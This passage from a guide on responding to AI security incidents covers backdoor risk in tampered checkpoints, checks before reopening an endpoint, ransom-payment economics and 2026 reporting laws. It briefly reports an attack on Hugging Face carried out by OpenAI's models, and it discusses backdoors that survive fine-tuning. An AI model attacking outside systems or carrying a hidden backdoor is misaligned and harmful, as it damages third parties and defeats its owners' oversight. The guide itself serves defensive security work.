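The choice is harder if the attacker may have altered the weights. Suppose the owner can either resume from a late checkpoint that might contain a backdoor, or go back to the clean checkpoint and repeat $423,936 of training. Let *q* be the probability of a backdoor and *H* the harm it would do, in dollars. The late checkpoint is cheaper only if *q* × *H* is less than $423,936. If *H* is $10 million, *q* must be below about 4.2%. Tests for backdoors are weak, so they can rarely lower a serious suspicion that far. The owner of a model that approves loans or controls other software should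 go back to the clean checkpoint, while the owner of an internal tool that suggests document titles probably needn't. Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data is no substitute, because a backdoor can survive it.

NIST warns that older models may share the flaw that caused an incident, and recommends testing them for drift, which is a loss of accuracy as the world changes. For example, a fraud detector from last year may be free of tampering but miss newer kinds of fraud.

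If the training data is gone but the finished weights are intact, the endpoint can stay open, because a model doesn't need its training data to answer. However, the owner can no longer correct or replace the model. If the weights are gone too, the owner has to reconstruct the dataset before retraining. Public web pages will have changed or disappeared, so a new collection won't be identical. Business records may still exist in the systems they came from. Judgements by paid experts are the hardest part to replace. At $5 each, 40,000 labelled examples would cost $200,000 to produce again. At 4 KB each, they fill only 160 MB, so the owner can afford to back them up even if backing up a petabyte of text is too expensive.

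A restored dataset also contains any records the owner has deleted since the backup, including personal data that people asked to have removed. The team needs a separate list of those deletions so it can repeat them before training starts.

### Reopening an endpoint

CISA wants a designated person to declare an incident over on established criteria. The same practice suits each endpoint, because people under pressure tend to lower a standard that nobody has written down. A team could reasonably require all of the following:

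- Responders have closed the route the intruder used. If they never found it, as in the school attack, the endpoint reopens with fewer users, tighter outbound rules and closer monitoring.
- The weights, adapters, tokenizer, templates and runtime match their outside digests.
- Every old credential fails when somebody tries it. A list of keys marked "revoked" is weaker evidence.
- A test connection from the serving machine to an unapproved address fails.
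- The model gives the expected answers to a fixed set of inputs saved before the intrusion. NIST also asks for normal accuracy and false-alarm rates before anyone confirms that a restored system is back to normal.

Comparing a restored model's individual answers with saved ones detects more faults than comparing average scores. On 1,000 test questions, a model that is right 92% of the time can score about 1.7 percentage points higher or lower by chance, which can hide a small fault. If the same weights run with the same settings and no random sampling, nearly all the answers should be identical to the saved ones. Thirty different answers would suggest a wrong template or library version, even if the score hadn't changed. This test finds mistakes in the restore but would not detect a hidden backdoor.

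Traffic should return in stages. The endpoint might serve 1% of requests for a day, then 10%, then all of them, with the previous clean copy ready to take over. For AI agents, Matsuoka recommends restoring network and messaging rights step by step after such trials. NIST adds that users need to know which version of the model the team restored. For example, a clerk who relied on last week's model should know that the restored one is three months older.

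The risk of another attack is high in the weeks after reopening. In the Semperis survey, 69% of ransomware victims had suffered more than one successful attack within a year, according to CBS News, though the survey doesn't show how many of these involved the same intruder. Closer monitoring should last at least as long as the original dwell time, and a month is a sensible minimum because some thieves wait a week before using a stolen key. An attempt to use a revoked credential is the most informative alert, since legitimate programs should have stopped using it. The team should also watch for new administrator accounts, unfamiliar outbound addresses and GPU programs that the scheduler didn't start, and should check every deployed model's digest daily, which takes only minutes.

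## Paying a ransom and telling others

An owner with a clean restore point has little reason to buy a decryption key. A ransom demand is harder to refuse when ransomware has encrypted the only copy of a model, or when the attacker threatens to publish stolen files. Whether or not the owner pays, several laws may require it to tell regulators, customers or investors about the attack, sometimes within days.

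### What a payment might buy

Ransomware operators sell a key that decrypts files, a promise to keep stolen files private, and extra time before they carry out a threat. In double extortion, they usually ask one price for the key and the promise together. The owner should value the two separately, because the owner can test the key on a few files, but nobody can confirm that every copy of a stolen file is gone.

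Victims can often gain time without paying. ENCFORGE's ransom note gave its victim seven days, and owners can use such a period, and any extension they negotiate, to revoke keys, warn customers and start retraining. But attackers may not keep to a schedule. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, describes a group that disappeared for several weeks in early 2020. When the group returned, it said a virus had made the whole team ill. Coveware took this for an excuse at the time but now thinks it was probably an early outbreak of COVID-19.

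Victims seem more willing to pay for a decryption key than for a promise not to leak stolen data. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid. Among Coveware's clients, only 15% of those who had suffered theft without encryption paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

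### Paying for a key

Buying a key for encrypted weights is a sensible choice only if all of these are true:

1. The owner has no other usable copy.
2. The operator has a working key and will hand it over.
3. Decrypting the files is quicker than rebuilding the model.
4. The payment and the remaining work cost less than rebuilding.
5. The law allows the payment.

Payment rates don't show how often the second premise holds. Operators who want future victims to pay have a reason to supply working keys, and Coveware had found the ransomware in the 2020 case fairly reliable until the group vanished. But JADEPUFFER's first victim would have paid for a key that nobody had saved. Before paying, the owner should have the operator decrypt several sample files, then check their digests against earlier records. The sample should include a very large file, since ransomware often handles those differently.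 It shouldn't include anything confidential, since the files go to criminals. An encrypted copy of a public model is ideal.

The third premise is often true once the key arrives. Rhysida encrypts so little of each large file that a good decryption program could repair the 50 TB volume from the earlier example in minutes, though checking the digests would take hours longer. But in 2021 Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid about $4.4 million for a decryption program so slow that the company kept restoring from backups, as Bloomberg reported at the time.

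Waiting for a decryption key can take longer than decrypting the files. A week of negotiation with 512 GPUs idle costs $258,048 at $3 per GPU-hour. If the training data has survived, the owner can start retraining on clean machines in the meantime, and the key will save less time each day. For example, if retraining takes ten days, a key that arrives after five days saves at most five days.

For the fourth premise, let *P* be the payment, *D* the cost of decrypting and checking the files, *R* the cost of rebuilding the model, and *s* the probability that the key restores it. An owner who pays and gets a useless key still has to rebuild, so paying costs *P* + *D* + (1 − *s*)*R* on average. That is less than *R* only if

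*P* + *D* < *s* × *R*.

Coveware's median payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000. With *D* at $20,000 and *s* at 80%, paying is cheaper when rebuilding would cost more than $212,500. The owner should therefore rebuild if the cost is at the bottom of Clark's range, $75,000. If it is at the top, $500,000, paying costs $270,000 on average and saves $230,000. A few victims of data theft paid very large sums, which raised the average payment to $1,880,612, more than the cost of rebuilding any model in Clark's range.

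Reinstalling machines and closing the intruder's way in cost the same whether or not the owner pays the ransom, so those costs don't belong in *R*. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident, but a decryption key wouldn't save all of that.

Decryption also restores each file as it was when the ransomware encrypted it, including any changes the intruder had already made. Decrypted weights therefore need the same checks as any other weights from the period of the intrusion. Because the criminals supply the decryption program, engineers should run it on an isolated machine and on copies of the encrypted files.

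The case for paying is strongest when the weights and the training data cannot otherwise be recovered, a test decryption has succeeded, and the ransom is well below the cost of starting again. An owner in that position may reasonably pay if the law permits it.

### Paying for silence about stolen weights

When police took over the systems of LockBit, a large ransomware group, in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware writes that many lawyers and incident responders used to defend these payments to LockBit by arguing that the group should keep its promises, because a group that publishes files after taking money will find it harder to collect from its next victim.

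LockBit's servers showed that the group had kept the data, but not that it had published any, so some victims who paid may have avoided publication. They still faced the risk of a later leak, sale or second demand. The same risk remained after a theft in June 2026 from Klue, a software company that held sales records for many other businesses. Somebody reportedly paid the group responsible, Icarus, to delete the data, but a different criminal group turned out to have samples and a list of the affected companies, so those companies remained exposed to new demands.

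An owner has no good way to estimate how much a payment lowers the probability of publication. The extortionist can show a video of files being deleted, or hand over a server, and still have a copy elsewhere. This matters because a small reduction could justify paying. If publication would cost the owner $5 million, a payment of $150,000 has to lower the probability by only three percentage points to break even.

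Paying a thief not to publish stolen model weights gives less protection than paying for the same promise about most stolen documents. An embarrassing email does most of its damage when other people read it, so the promise at least addresses the main harm. A thief who keeps the promise can still run a model privately, study it for weaknesses or sell it to one customer. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, those uses are the main danger, and payment prevents none of them. Owners of stolen weights should generally refuse to pay, and spend the money on replacing exposed keys and repairing the defences that the stolen copy has weakened.

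### Money for further attacks

Victims paid ransomware groups about $820 million in 2025, and fewer than 30% of victims paid. These figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and appear in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Each payment helps fund attacks on others, which is the main argument for a legal ban. Victims facing ruin rarely refuse to pay for that reason, because refusing mostly benefits strangers.

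On 3 December 2026 the British government announced a ban that would stop public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) says that criminals will lose interest in targets that aren't allowed to pay. Help Net Security, citing the BBC, reports that the ban would also cover demands based on stolen data alone, and that sanctions for paying would include fines.

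People who deal with these attacks doubt that the ban will deter many of them. At an early 2025 workshop run by RUSI, a British defence think tank, some participants argued that most attackers are opportunists who don't choose victims by country. They put the UK's share of victims worldwide below 10%. If British victims made 5% of all payments and the ban stopped every one, the groups would lose about $41 million of the $820 million they receive. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT expects attackers to turn to organisations outside the ban and fears that victims who obey it will face long disruption.

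A ban in one country probably won't shrink the ransomware business much, but public bodies there could no longer rely on payment instead of backups. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, takes the same view. Any ban would be hardest on an organisation that has lost its only copy of some data.

### The payment rules in December 2026

The United States has no general federal ban on ransom payments, but it forbids payments to people and groups under sanctions. Under Treasury Department guidance, last updated in September 2021, a payer can face civil penalties even without knowing who received the money, and so can the insurers, banks and negotiators who help. Treasury treats a prompt, full report to law enforcement as a reason for leniency. It normally refuses requests for permission to pay a sanctioned group.

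A victim may be unable to check whether the attacker is under sanctions. LockBit's leader has been on the US sanctions list since 2024, and Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since the same year, according to the Cabinet Office. But JADEPUFFER's victims would know little more about their attacker than an email address and a Bitcoin address. Contacting the police before paying can make the payment unnecessary. In June 2024 the FBI said it had more than 7,000 LockBit decryption keys and asked victims to come forward.

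The British plan isn't law yet. The government intends to put it in the National Security Bill, but gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would enforce the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. The announcement names hospitals, schools and councils but not universities, so whether the ban covers a university's cluster will depend on the bill's wording. Private companies outside the ban could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and report any payment, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. An earlier proposal would have made them notify the government before paying, but the December announcement didn't mention that requirement.

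The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report a ransom payment to CISA within 24 hours of making it. Until the final rule takes effect, these reports are voluntary for most companies. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The proposed version would require a company to report a payment even if the attack itself was too small to report, as Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) explains.

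### Which laws require a report

Some laws apply as soon as somebody copies or alters certain files. Others apply only when harm follows.

| Law or code | Who reports | Deadline | Is copying or altering weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | No, somebody must be killed or injured |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No, for the same reason |
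| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | 5 days for a serious security breach | Copying probably is; altering may be |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours | Only if the weights contain personal data |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Companies listed in the US | 4 business days after judging the incident material | Yes, if it matters to investors |
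| CIRCIA, not yet in effect | Mostly larger companies in 16 sectors | 72 hours | Probably, if the loss is substantial |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as an incident only if it results in "death or bodily injury". The other three incident categories concern catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and models that deceive their developers.

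Suppose a thief copies a frontier model in March, the developer finds out the next day, and the copy helps somebody cause an injury in September. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft in March. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer learns of the injury and connects it to the theft, which it may never do. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to events that already meet the law's definition of an incident, so on a literal reading it doesn't cover a dangerous theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

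The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words about weights. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts its 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. The original version, also published by the New York State Senate, instead counted theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under that test, a developer might have had to report the March theft in the same month.

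The original test suits stolen weights better, because an authority that hears of a theft only after an injury is too late to prepare. Its drawbacks are that developers would have argued about how much risk is enough, and that early reports would expose sensitive details of their security to more people.

California's threshold for reporting is high. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI rules out three of the four categories and finds it unclear whether the attack met the fourth, on deceptive models. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and has since asked California for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI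 law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Illinois will add its own 72-hour deadline in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. Denying a theft may therefore be illegal even where staying silent about it is allowed.

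The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and lists exfiltration of weights as an example. A developer could argue that a theft that causes no such harm falls outside the Act's definition, but reporting it is safer for a company that has signed the code.

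GDPR applies when a security breach destroys, alters or exposes personal data, or makes it unavailable. If an intruder copies or encrypts an insurer's claims documents, the insurer may therefore have to report the breach even if nobody has misused them. It has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to do so, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. GDPR doesn't mention models, but European regulators decided in December 2024 that some, though not all, contain personal data from their training, so the owner of stolen weights has to assess what its own model has memorised. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches, so companies should confirm which version is in force.

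The SEC's rule protects investors. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that it will continue to apply alongside CIRCIA. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a company whose value depends on one model, the theft of that model could easily be material even before anyone has used the copy, while the theft of a copy of a public model wouldn't be. A company that pays a ransom still has to assess whether the incident as a whole is material.

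CIRCIA could have the widest effect on theft and tampering. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the proposed rule applies to a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and is expected to take effect in early 2027. Stolen weights are a loss of confidentiality, and altered weights are a loss of integrity. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, but the final rule may be narrower.

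These deadlines do not replace duties in a contract. A supplier that stores customers' keys may have promised to report a breach within 24 hours, even if no law requires it. Under GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. US states also have their own rules on personal details such as licence numbers, which is why Uber filed notices in several states.

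### Early notice or complete notice

Companies have good reasons to delay telling others about an attack. An early notice can alert an intruder who is still inside, worry customers who turn out to be unaffected, and contain mistakes that lawyers will quote later. Fireworks, for example, had to correct its first account of what the intruder had reached. Customers may also stop reading a company's notices if it issues several alarming ones.

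For stolen credentials, these reasons rarely outweigh the cost of delay. Suppose a supplier knows that an intruder could have read the keys of 300 customers, but needs a week to establish that only 60 sets were taken. If it tells everyone at once, 240 customers replace their keys unnecessarily, which costs them $48,000 at two hours each and $100 an hour. If thieves' use of just 12 of the 60 sets cost about $50,000 per set, as it did for each of the two keys that Wiz followed, waiting a week could cost $600,000.

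When weights are stolen, however, taking a day to confirm which version leaked before telling customers does little harm, because most of them can't do anything useful in the first hour after they find out. A bank that uses the leaked model to detect fraud is an exception, because it can add other checks straight away.

An owner that is still watching or removing an intruder can tell customers to replace their keys without saying how it detected the attack. Before telling them, the owner should revoke any credentials it controls. If the intruder may be reading the owner's email, the owner should phone the customers most at risk.

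Most reporting rules allow for an incomplete first report. SB 53 lets developers amend a report, the proposed CIRCIA rule requires supplements when new information appears, and GDPR lets organisations provide details in stages. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks until a serious incident is resolved. A first notice is most harmful when readers mistake a provisional finding for a final one.

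### What a useful first notice contains

SB 53 asks for very little in a report to the state: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That may be enough to alert an official. Customers need to know what to do, so a notice to them should contain:

- The earliest date on which the intruder could have had access, as well as the date of discovery. Customers need the earlier one to search their own logs.
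- Every type of credential and data that the affected systems held. "Keys used in evaluation jobs" is too narrow if the intruder could also have reached other stores.
- Instructions that a customer can follow immediately, such as which keys to revoke, where to revoke them, and which to replace first.
- The addresses, account names or file digests that would reveal the intruder's activity on the customer's side.
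- The names and digests of any model versions that may have been altered, and of the last version known to be good.
- What investigators have examined so far, and what they haven't.
- The time of the next update, and a telephone number that a person answers.

The sixth item determines how far customers can rely on the rest. A company could go beyond reporting that it found no evidence of access and write: "Our logs for the model store are complete from 1 to 6 October and show no reads by the intruder. We have no logs for the evaluation store, so please treat everything in it as stolen."

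People whose personal details have leaked need to know which details leaked and how to watch for fraud, which is different from what the engineers who manage keys need to know. Uber is offering its drivers free credit monitoring, according to TechRadar.

When a later finding contradicts the first notice, the correction should identify the sentence that was wrong and state what customers who relied on it must now do. For example, a company that had told customers their datasets were safe should explicitly withdraw that assurance and ask them to search the datasets for passwords and keys.
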